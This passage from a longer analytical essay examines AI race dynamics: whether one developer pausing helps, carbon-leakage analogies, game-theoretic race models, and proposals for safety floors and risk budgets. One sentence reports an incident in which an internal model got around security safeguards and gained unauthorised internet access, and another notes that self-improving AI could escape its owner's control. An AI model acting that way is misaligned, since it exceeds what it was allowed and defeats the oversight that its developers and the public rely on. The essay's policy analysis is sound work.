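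He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) centres its criticism on this point. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set a better example, Anthropic leads others to copy both the racing and the example, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, the other four developers' 1% already includes some risk that the fifth causes, and would fall if the fifth stopped.

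Williams and Freund suggest that a stop could also work as a warning. Governments would find it harder to dismiss a company that gives up billions in revenue than one that calls its product dangerous and keeps building it. If this warning led the four remaining developers to each cut their risk from 1% to 0.9%, the total would fall to 3.6%. If they instead rushed in response and their risk rose to 1.2% each, the total would be 4.7%. If these were the only two possibilities, staying would be safer only if the chance of rushing were at least 75%.

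The best available test is what has happened since companies began to delay training, but it is a poor one. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's essay within hours with their own, which proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This response doesn't suggest that OpenAI was seizing the chance to get ahead. But its delay and Anthropic's were both short, and a company can endorse limits in public while it continues to compete. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as ruling out pacing the frontier alone. Anthropic has since done so for six weeks, though its main rival had already slowed down.

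### Restraint as a norm

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace objects to treating every competitive pressure as overwhelming. People who reason this way assume that any incentive to build AI will prevail and that any regulation with gaps is worthless. She thinks the effects are usually finite, so their size matters. On this view, a benefit to rivals isn't enough to justify rejecting a pause unless it outweighs the risk that the pause removes.

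Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than it looks, even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

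Grace's most relevant example is human cloning and genetic modification. Countries might gain a competitive advantage from them, yet hardly any pursue them, even without an explicit agreement. When a scientist in China edited babies' genes, China imprisoned him. Grace argues that coordination often comes from shared beliefs about what is harmful or unacceptable, and doesn't always need a treaty.

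These cases refute the idea that someone always builds whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about a company that stops alone, because in most of them a regulator or a widespread taboo restrained everyone in the field. Unlike cloning, AI already receives enormous sums from several companies and governments. One company's pause would help create a norm only if others came to see continuing as disreputable, and there is little sign of that yet. Grace also wrote before ChatGPT had made AI a mass-market product that major companies competed over. Her point about quantities still holds, but the commercial pressure is now much greater.

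### Does strict national regulation move the danger abroad?

Governments face the same choice as companies. Grace reports the usual objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, that efforts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies, leaving less careful people elsewhere to decide the outcome.

Climate policy provides the best measurements of this effect. Carbon leakage occurs when one country's limits on emissions cause emissions to rise elsewhere. The leakage rate is the increase abroad divided by the cut at home. At a rate of 25%, a national cut of 100 tonnes lowers global emissions by 75 tonnes. The policy raises global emissions only if the rate exceeds 100%.

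Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion's 2014 review of 25 modelling studies found typical leakage rates of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. The average fell to 6% when countries also charged for the carbon in imported goods. Studies of real policies give mixed results. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with binding Kyoto Protocol targets imported about 8% more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without such targets. This increase shows that some displacement took place, but it is not a leakage rate. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market moved manufacturing emissions abroad in its early years.

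Anthropic's argument for continuing implies a leakage rate above 100%, far more than anyone has found for carbon. Leakage could plausibly be worse for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, but AI development may become more dangerous when it moves to a less careful developer. In the example with five companies, each unit of activity is twice as risky at the other four, so the leakage rate reaches 100% when only half of the activity moves. The European carbon market also began with low prices and many free permits, which gave companies little reason to leave. A national ban on training frontier models would give AI developers a much stronger reason.

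Nobody appears to have measured whether AI regulation moves frontier development abroad, but there is some evidence about the use of AI. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers on the software platform GitHub after Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline in the country in 2023. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing the block increased. People can evade a national ban on an online service within days, but moving a frontier laboratory takes much longer because it needs specialised staff, data centres and a great deal of electricity.

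A state can also write its rules so that developers don't avoid them by moving abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they are based. This protects against displacement only as long as the developer wants European customers. It does little about a model that a foreign company or government trains for its own use.

This last possibility is the main reason Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. His concern is partly about who would hold power, which a calculation of accident risk leaves out. In his view, even a perfectly safe Chinese system could be a disaster if the Chinese government used it to dominate others.

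But the objection is stronger against a long halt than against a short delay. If Chinese developers trail by six to seven months in general, as their best open model did on cybersecurity in October, a six-week pause by every American company would use up about a fifth of the lead, and a year-long pause would use up all of it. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Both support tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up while American ones waited.

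## Can fear of catastrophe make a race faster?

A developer or state with a clear lead can delay briefly without losing it. One that expects a less careful rival to finish first may hurry, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the more urgent this may seem. Economists and philosophers have built several models of such races. In some, greater danger slows the race, while in others it makes no difference or speeds it up. The results differ mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what the rival will do.

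### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

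A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Amodei's view that even a perfectly safe Chinese system could be a disaster implies a fairly high e.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth es. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

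s = µ / (en)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, and it rises with the number of teams because a team that will probably not win gives up less by taking risks.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
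| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capability, because the leading team then bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. With e at 1, a team that is ahead by only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. It would be more careful if it didn't know how close its rival was.

Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

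In this model, fear of a rival's success speeds up the race, while fear of disaster slows it down. Suppose the teams at first consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, then come to see a disaster as twice as far below their own success as before. This lowers e from 1 to 0.5. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the risk then falls from 60% to 20%.

### Why a shared loss can cancel out

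In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. The AI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The leader also pays an investment I, and the follower gets a share S of the value of a safe AI. Their expected payoffs are:

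- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. It therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds the pre-emption threshold:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D has no effect on this threshold. A player that asked only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would wait until the leader's payoff was positive. That happens at the survival threshold:

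(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

If the investment is 1, D is 10, π is 0.5 and the follower gains nothing, the pre-emption threshold is 2 and the survival threshold is 12. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because each player would rather deploy than follow even though it expects to lose by deploying. If the AI is worth 8, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower 5. A worse catastrophe would not deter either player. Doubling D to 20, for example, raises the survival threshold to 22 but leaves the pre-emption threshold at 2.

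### The saviour premium

So far, a greater danger only fails to slow the race. It can speed the race up if a player believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. With nothing for the follower, the advantage of leading is then

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the value a player sees in preventing a more dangerous rival from deploying first, and it grows with D.

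With the investment still at 1 and D at 10, a player that gives both its own AI and its rival's a 0.6 probability of being safe has a pre-emption threshold of 1.67. If it gives the rival's AI a probability of only 0.5, the threshold falls to 0. If D is also 20, the threshold falls to −1.67, so the player would deploy first even if a safe AI would lose money.

The unilateralist's curse depends on an honest error, but the incentive to go first can arise even if all of a player's estimates are correct. If the rival really is more dangerous and will deploy, going first does reduce the risk. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them is right.

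Hurrying also uses up the advantage. Tan assumes that π rises with τ, the time a player spends on safety research, according to π = 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is how fast the research makes AI safer. If a player that would have reached a π of 0.6 cuts its research time by about a quarter to get ahead, it reaches only 0.5.

### Liability and prize-sharing

The first of Tan's two main remedies is a penalty that only the leader can incur. The leader would deposit money before deployment and lose it if the AI had no independent safety certificate. In the original example, a penalty of 10 for an unsafe AI raises the pre-emption threshold from 2 to 12, and a penalty of 20 raises it to 22. Tan recommends the larger penalty, equal to 2D, because the two players together lose 2D in a catastrophe. At the threshold of 22, their combined expected payoff is zero.

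He acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The rule is more practical for disasters that society would survive, and even a smaller deposit would discourage some unsafe deployments. His formula applies the penalty only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but an uncertified developer would lose its deposit either way. If π is 0.5, a certain loss of 10 has the same effect on the threshold as an even chance of losing 20.

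The second remedy is to share the prize, which makes following more attractive. In the example, the pre-emption and survival thresholds meet when the follower's share is 5/11, or about 45%. Tan's own condition looks stricter, since he requires the pre-emption threshold to reach the point where the two players together break even. But it always gives the same share:

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

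Where the pre-emption and survival thresholds meet, the leader and the follower each have a payoff of zero, so their combined payoff is also zero. In the example, the thresholds meet at a value of 22.

Smaller shares help surprisingly little. If the follower gets 30%, the thresholds are 5 and about 17, so the suicide region starts later but is slightly wider than before. At 50%, neither player ever wants to go first, because the follower gets the same reward without paying for the investment. Tan would accept some delay of this kind as a margin of safety. A harder problem is that states most fear losing military power, which a treaty cannot divide as easily as profits.

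### What if the rival would also wait?

Tan compares leading with following, but leaves out the possibility that both players wait. He justifies this by assuming that the race has already begun and that the rival will deploy. His own comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much depends on these assumptions. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire survives, so it loses nothing by waiting. With the same numbers as in the first example, the threshold for a first strike would be 12 instead of 2, and it would rise with D.

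Now suppose that both players in the AI race can wait, for a payoff of 0 each. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With D back at 10, the payoffs to one player are:

| Value of the AI | Player's choice | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Wait | 0 | −5 |
| 8 | Deploy | −2 | −3.5 |
| 16 | Wait | 0 | −5 |
| 16 | Deploy | 2 | −1.5 |

At a value of 8, which is inside the suicide region, each player does best by copying the other. This is a stag hunt, and a player should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is at least 43%. If D doubles to 20, a chance of 18% is enough, so fear of catastrophe makes restraint easier. At a value of 16, which is above the suicide region, deploying is better whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if neither deployed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve.

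Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, include mutual restraint from the start. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives A and the second receives B. At equal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. Restraint by both is stable if

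c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost c is below 24, and a stag hunt if it is above 24. But if the rival accelerates, both countries bear c whatever the first country does, so c doesn't affect the first country's choice, as with D in Tan's model. A country should therefore hold back only if c multiplied by the probability that its rival will hold back is more than 24. If c is 30, it needs to be more than 80% confident that its rival will hold back, and if c is 60, more than 40%.

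Tan replies that the RAND model describes countries that have not yet begun to race. But the two models give the same result when a rival is certain to go ahead, and they differ in whether they assume that certainty.

Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches. In a multi-round version of the RAND model, countries also earn money from ordinary AI progress while they wait. Suppose c is only 10, so that accelerating has a net gain of 14. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns about 0.74 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn 14 more per round.

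### When speed changes the danger

The loss cancels out only because the RAND model gives c the same value whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that c is 30 if one accelerates and 60 if both do, as might happen if the main danger were separate accidents. With the same A, B and x, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 6 by holding back and 0 by accelerating. Holding back would then be the best choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the countries' strategies. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

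*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they advance their capabilities at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

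The firms cannot sustain a safe pace if the constant rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra profit growth they get by racing together instead of keeping to a safe pace. If the rate is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium (no firm gains by deviating alone), and constant racing is not. Between the two limits, the firms may either race or keep to a safe pace. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing.

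A disaster is as much a shared loss here as in Tan's model, but here a firm can make one less likely by slowing down, because its rival may slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of racing. Three companies share the danger, and each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. They also compete for a commercial prize that favours whoever arrives first. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario of 18 months at full speed and a 75% risk of catastrophe. If arriving first no longer helped the companies win the prize, they would take 55 months and the risk would be 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each counted the full danger of its own speed, the risk would be 33%. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would take 18 months, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.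 They suggest that much of the risk would remain even if each company counted the full danger of its own speed.

The models also differ on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer firms can hide new capabilities, the harder it is to sustain a safe pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, hiding capabilities reduces the danger, because teams choose a safety level only once and news of a close rival can only push them to take more risk. Firms that can respond to each other over time can also use that news to deter cheating. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while rivals are far from finishing, but warns that a player that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

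### Is racing in anyone's interest?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before rejecting it. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who gets it first, and that others are racing too. They add that developing AGI earlier would bring its benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their research.

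The reply is that racing leaves less time to make each generation of AI safe. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests to determine when developers should stop, which are of little use to a developer that won't. Avoiding some dangers, such as a preventive war by the losing side, requires political agreements that better AI cannot speed up much.

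Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would take everything. A country might need to be far ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and they could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. AI that improved itself fast enough to create such a lead might also escape its owner's control, in which case nobody would win.

They summarise the argument in payoff tables. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone is worth 4, mutual racing is worth 2, and being left behind is worth 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and racing alone to 3 because it might not bring dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case would be stronger if they also counted the risk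 of catastrophe against a country that races alone, which would reduce its payoff below 3 and produce a stag hunt.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a version of this stronger argument. They argue that if superintelligent AI would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race is so dangerous that states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the usual argument that if we don't build it, someone worse will.

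Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do about a rival that is certain to race, because they argue that no rival is. They also argue that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and many developers still published their models' weights. Tan, however, thinks the United States and China were already accelerating.

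### Do companies and states reason this way?

Company leaders have often argued that they must stay ahead for the sake of safety. In Tan's examples, Amodei argues that being at the frontier gives Anthropic influence over the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk presents xAI as a corrective to misaligned rivals, and Sam Altman argues for democratic, American-led AI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives. One of Anthropic's reasons for not stopping alone is a similar concern about less careful developers.

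Governments talk more about losing than about safety. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Trump administration has argued against regulation by citing the danger of losing ground to competitors. The paper warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

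Such statements show that decision-makers know the argument and find it useful, but not that it determines what they do. A company interested only in profit would also have reason to say that the world is safer if it leads. Tan points out that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025, as experts were warning of catastrophe. But it would also have accelerated if the people in charge had not believed the experts.

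*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development, which supports the idea that racers take more risks when they expect to lose. But the experiment varied a risk that fell only on the individual player, so it can't show whether people ignore a catastrophe that would strike everyone.

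The events of 2026 are a better test of one of Tan's predictions. He expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led to measures such as liability or prize-sharing, and that it could speed up developers who consider themselves the safest. Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis voiced support soon after Amodei called for slower development in September. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are only weak evidence against the prediction, because they were short and only OpenAI's followed an incident, which was far from catastrophic. They fit a stag hunt somewhat better, since Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI did.

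## Could common standards or a total limit on risk close the gap?

If developers would slow down only if their rivals did, they need a rule that binds all of them. A common floor is a minimum safety standard that every developer must meet and may exceed. A risk budget is a limit on aggregate risk, which a regulator divides among developers or activities.

Pollution policy uses both approaches. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) explains that credit programmes set an emissions baseline for each company, so total emissions can still rise as an economy grows, while cap-and-trade limits the total. The paper proposes capping the computing power that companies use to serve consumers, but its aim is to encourage efficiency rather than to prevent catastrophes.

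A floor can greatly reduce total risk without capping it. Suppose five developers have independent annual risks of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%, for a total of 7.5%. A floor that limits each developer to 1% cuts the total to 3.6%. If five more developers then enter, each at 1%, the total rises to 8.4%, which is higher than before the floor.

### A shared formula for harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to work out what a common floor should be for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. For the two kinds of misuse, they start from expected harm:

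expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over every type of attack.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, with each success costing $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. If a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview were available to anyone, it would add 5,000 attempts, 60% of them successful. The extra harm would be $12 billion if the existing attackers' success rate stayed at 50%, or $32 billion if AI raised it to 60% as well.

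They then multiply the harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The totals below cover ten types of cyberattack.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $136 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $68 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39 billion |
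| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the amount of damage at which California and New York law treat an event as a catastrophe. The comparison is rough, because California's figure applies to a single incident, while most of the $68 billion comes from many small frauds and thefts.

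Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have little support. They guessed the multipliers, and they chose the figures for each type of attack so that the harm without AI would total $500 billion, an outside estimate with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% success rate comes from a test on a simulated network, while multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4%. Their conclusion about unrestricted public access is still fairly robust, since even the lowest baseline gives $14 billion. Their conclusion that vetted access is safe enough is much weaker, because it depends on keeping nearly all attackers out.

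The floor they propose for cyberattacks would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network using at most 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. In tests, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never did. Both would so have crossed the floor in April 2026. Anthropic's own policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so its restrictions on Mythos Preview were a separate choice.

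The statistical rule needs work. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, it applies the floor only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the chosen type of interval, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so the floor applies. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, in which case the floor would not apply.

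The floor also doesn't specify which safeguards a developer must add. Without a shared standard for what those safeguards must achieve, two companies could cross the floor on the same day and respond very differently.

### Biology and automated research

The same formula gives no usable floor for biological weapons. There has been no successful sophisticated biological attack in modern times, so researchers cannot check their estimates of N, P or h against experience. Here P is the probability that an attacker chooses an agent, obtains it, enhances it, prepares it for use, delivers it and avoids detection. Language models help most with planning, but that may make little difference if attackers still fail in the laboratory.

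The available tests don't fill the gap. Some are too easy for current models, and others cover only part of the process. Anthropic's own trials come closest to covering all of it. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores on laboratory plans by a factor of 1.82, and Opus 4.5 raised them by a factor of 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so these differences could be due to chance, and other researchers cannot repeat the trials.

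Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future floor might look like. It would apply if experts' estimates implied that AI had, for example, doubled an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with the hardest physical stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that all companies accept. The companies' existing rules are worded similarly at the lower level of danger, but Anthropic calls its own wording a poor guide to the risk.

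For automated AI research, the proposed floor is based on the speed of progress instead of harm. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months, measured on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The floor is meant to reconcile OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speed-up for "several months", with Anthropic's doubling. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 12 extra months of progress, as does a year at twice the normal speed.

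Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than the best model Anthropic had released about four months earlier. That is 2.7 times the trend, which exceeds Anthropic's own threshold of twice the trend but does not cross the floor. A floor that every company has already accepted can't be stricter than the most lenient company's rule.

This floor has the advantage that its trend comes from a fixed period, so faster progress does not gradually raise the baseline. But the floor applies to each company separately. If five companies all advanced at four times the trend, none would cross it.

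### Limits per plant, per flight and for society

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. Regulators already do this for nuclear power and aviation. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators in these industries must prove they meet the regulator's limit to get a licence.

The US nuclear regulator requires each reactor's yearly chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000, and its yearly chance of a large release of radiation to be below 1 in a million. In a country with 100 independent reactors at exactly these limits, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 1% a year and 33% over 40 years. The chance of a large release over 40 years would be 0.4%. Neither limit caps the number of reactors, but each one needs a licence to be built, so the regulator can stop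 the total from growing.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours works similarly. At that limit, one aircraft flying continuously would have such a failure about every 114,000 years, while a fleet with 10,000 aircraft always in the air would have one about every 11 years.

Many regulators also set societal limits, which apply to events that kill many people at once. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable chance of an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. These limits account for the size of a disaster, but they usually apply to a particular facility or activity, so they don't limit the total risk from a whole industry either.

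US rules for rocket launches come closer to a budget. They used to set three separate limits of 30 in a million for each launch, for falling debris, toxic gas and the blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, so a launch company can now accept more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from toxic gas. The total allowed per launch hardly changed, since the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

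Researchers have proposed similar budgets for AI, but each covers a single organisation or system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests that a developer could divide a fixed amount of risk among capabilities, for example allowing more for coding and less for biology. *CENTRY* (2026) divides the risk of one AI system among its data, hardware and models. Dividing a budget among competitors is harder, because each would like the others to have less.

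### Dividing a 1% limit

Suppose a regulator wants to cap the total risk from all developers at 1% a year. This limit is 10,000 times higher than the loosest one in the survey for an event with 1,000 deaths, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The regulator issues 100 permits, each allowing a developer to pose a risk of 0.01% for a year. Total risk cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks, so the limit holds whether or not the developers' failures are related.

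Five developers want to operate and, with their current systems, would need 150 permits in total. Each developer expects to earn $10 billion from a year of operation.

| Developer | Permits needed | Equal shares | Auction | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

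With equal shares, A and B can carry on as they are, while C, D and E have to make their systems safer. A could sell its ten spare permits to C if the regulator allowed trade.

In an auction, A can pay up to $1 billion per permit, since it needs only ten to earn its $10 billion. E needs fifty, so it can pay only $200 million each. The four safest developers therefore win all the permits, and E has to reduce its risk or stop. But this works only because the five expect equal profits. If E expected to earn $60 billion, it could pay $1.2 billion per permit and outbid everyone, including A. A military project might also outbid the companies, even if it expected no profit.

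In the last column, the most dangerous developers apply first. E and D take 90 permits between them, C gets the remaining 10, and the two safest developers get none. Allocating permits this way would reward haste, which a regulator worried about a race should especially want to avoid.

Now a sixth developer, F, enters, as safe as A and expecting the same profit. With equal shares, every developer's allowance falls from 20 permits to about 17, so B, which had just enough, must cut its risk by a sixth. In a new auction, F wins ten permits and D gets only 30 of the 40 it needs. Under first come, first served, F gets nothing until someone else gives up permits. The total stays at 1% in all three cases, but it would have risen under a fixed limit per developer.

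Adding up individual risks can also make the budget stricter than necessary. If all five original developers had the same fault, and any catastrophe at a safer developer would also happen at E, the total risk without any permits would be 0.5%, already within the 1% limit. A regulator that knew this could issue more permits, but it would have to be very sure that the failures overlapped.

A budget also gives developers no reason to use less than their share unless they can sell the rest. British nuclear regulators address this by requiring operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the unacceptable level. A regulator could require the same of A, which would otherwise have no reason to reduce its risk.

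### Why uncertain estimates make a budget hard to run

A regulator cannot measure risk the way it measures tonnes of carbon dioxide. If five developers each operated for a year without a catastrophe, that would be almost no evidence that the annual risk per developer was below 0.2%. Showing that with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 1,500 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years for the five of them, and AI systems change completely in far less time.

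The regulator would therefore have to rely on models and expert judgment, and developers would have a reason to produce low estimates. Suppose E underestimates its risk tenfold and believes it needs only five permits. It can bid up to $2 billion for each, and it wins them. D has to cut its risk slightly because only 35 permits are left. The permits still add up to 1%, but the true total risk is 1.45%. This is another instance of the winner's curse, in which an auction tends to favour developers that underestimate their own risk.

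*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety for uncertainty of this kind. If risk estimates could be ten times too low, the regulator would have to issue 10 permits instead of 100, and A alone could use all 10. A margin large enough to cover the uncertainty might therefore stop most frontier development. Some people would welcome that, but the regulator should then make that decision openly.

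Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could improve risk estimates by checking companies' calculations, requiring outside assessors, or asking different assessors about separate stages of an attack so that no one person controls the final figure. For now, they want risk limits only to inform decisions, so a company that exceeded one might simply have to notify its regulator or run more tests. That is sensible for a single release, but a budget for total risk would not limit the total if it were used only to inform decisions.

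There are currently few risk figures to add up. Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or provided for estimating probabilities. They argue that even a guess is better than no number, because others can criticise it. This seems right as a demand for openness, but it is a weaker argument for using such numbers to divide up permits, since a developer could lose its business because of somebody's guess.

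In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes a more ambitious way to estimate risk. A public or outside agency would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, and high estimates would trigger regulation. Using the same method for every company would make the estimates comparable, but they would be hard to verify for events that have never happened, and few companies would welcome the access.

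Even if risk could be estimated perfectly, a strict limit on it would leave the length of development uncertain. In Gan's model of a single developer, the strongest AI system would pose 57 times the monthly risk limit if nobody did any safety research. Halving the risk would take 2.9 months even if all computing power went to safety, so meeting the limit would take about 17 months. The model allows 30 months before a rival could catch up. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, meeting the limit would take 34 months, and the regulator would have to give up the limit or let a rival catch up. A rule that fixed the amount of computing power for safety research would keep development on schedule but leave the risk uncertain.

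### What existing laws require

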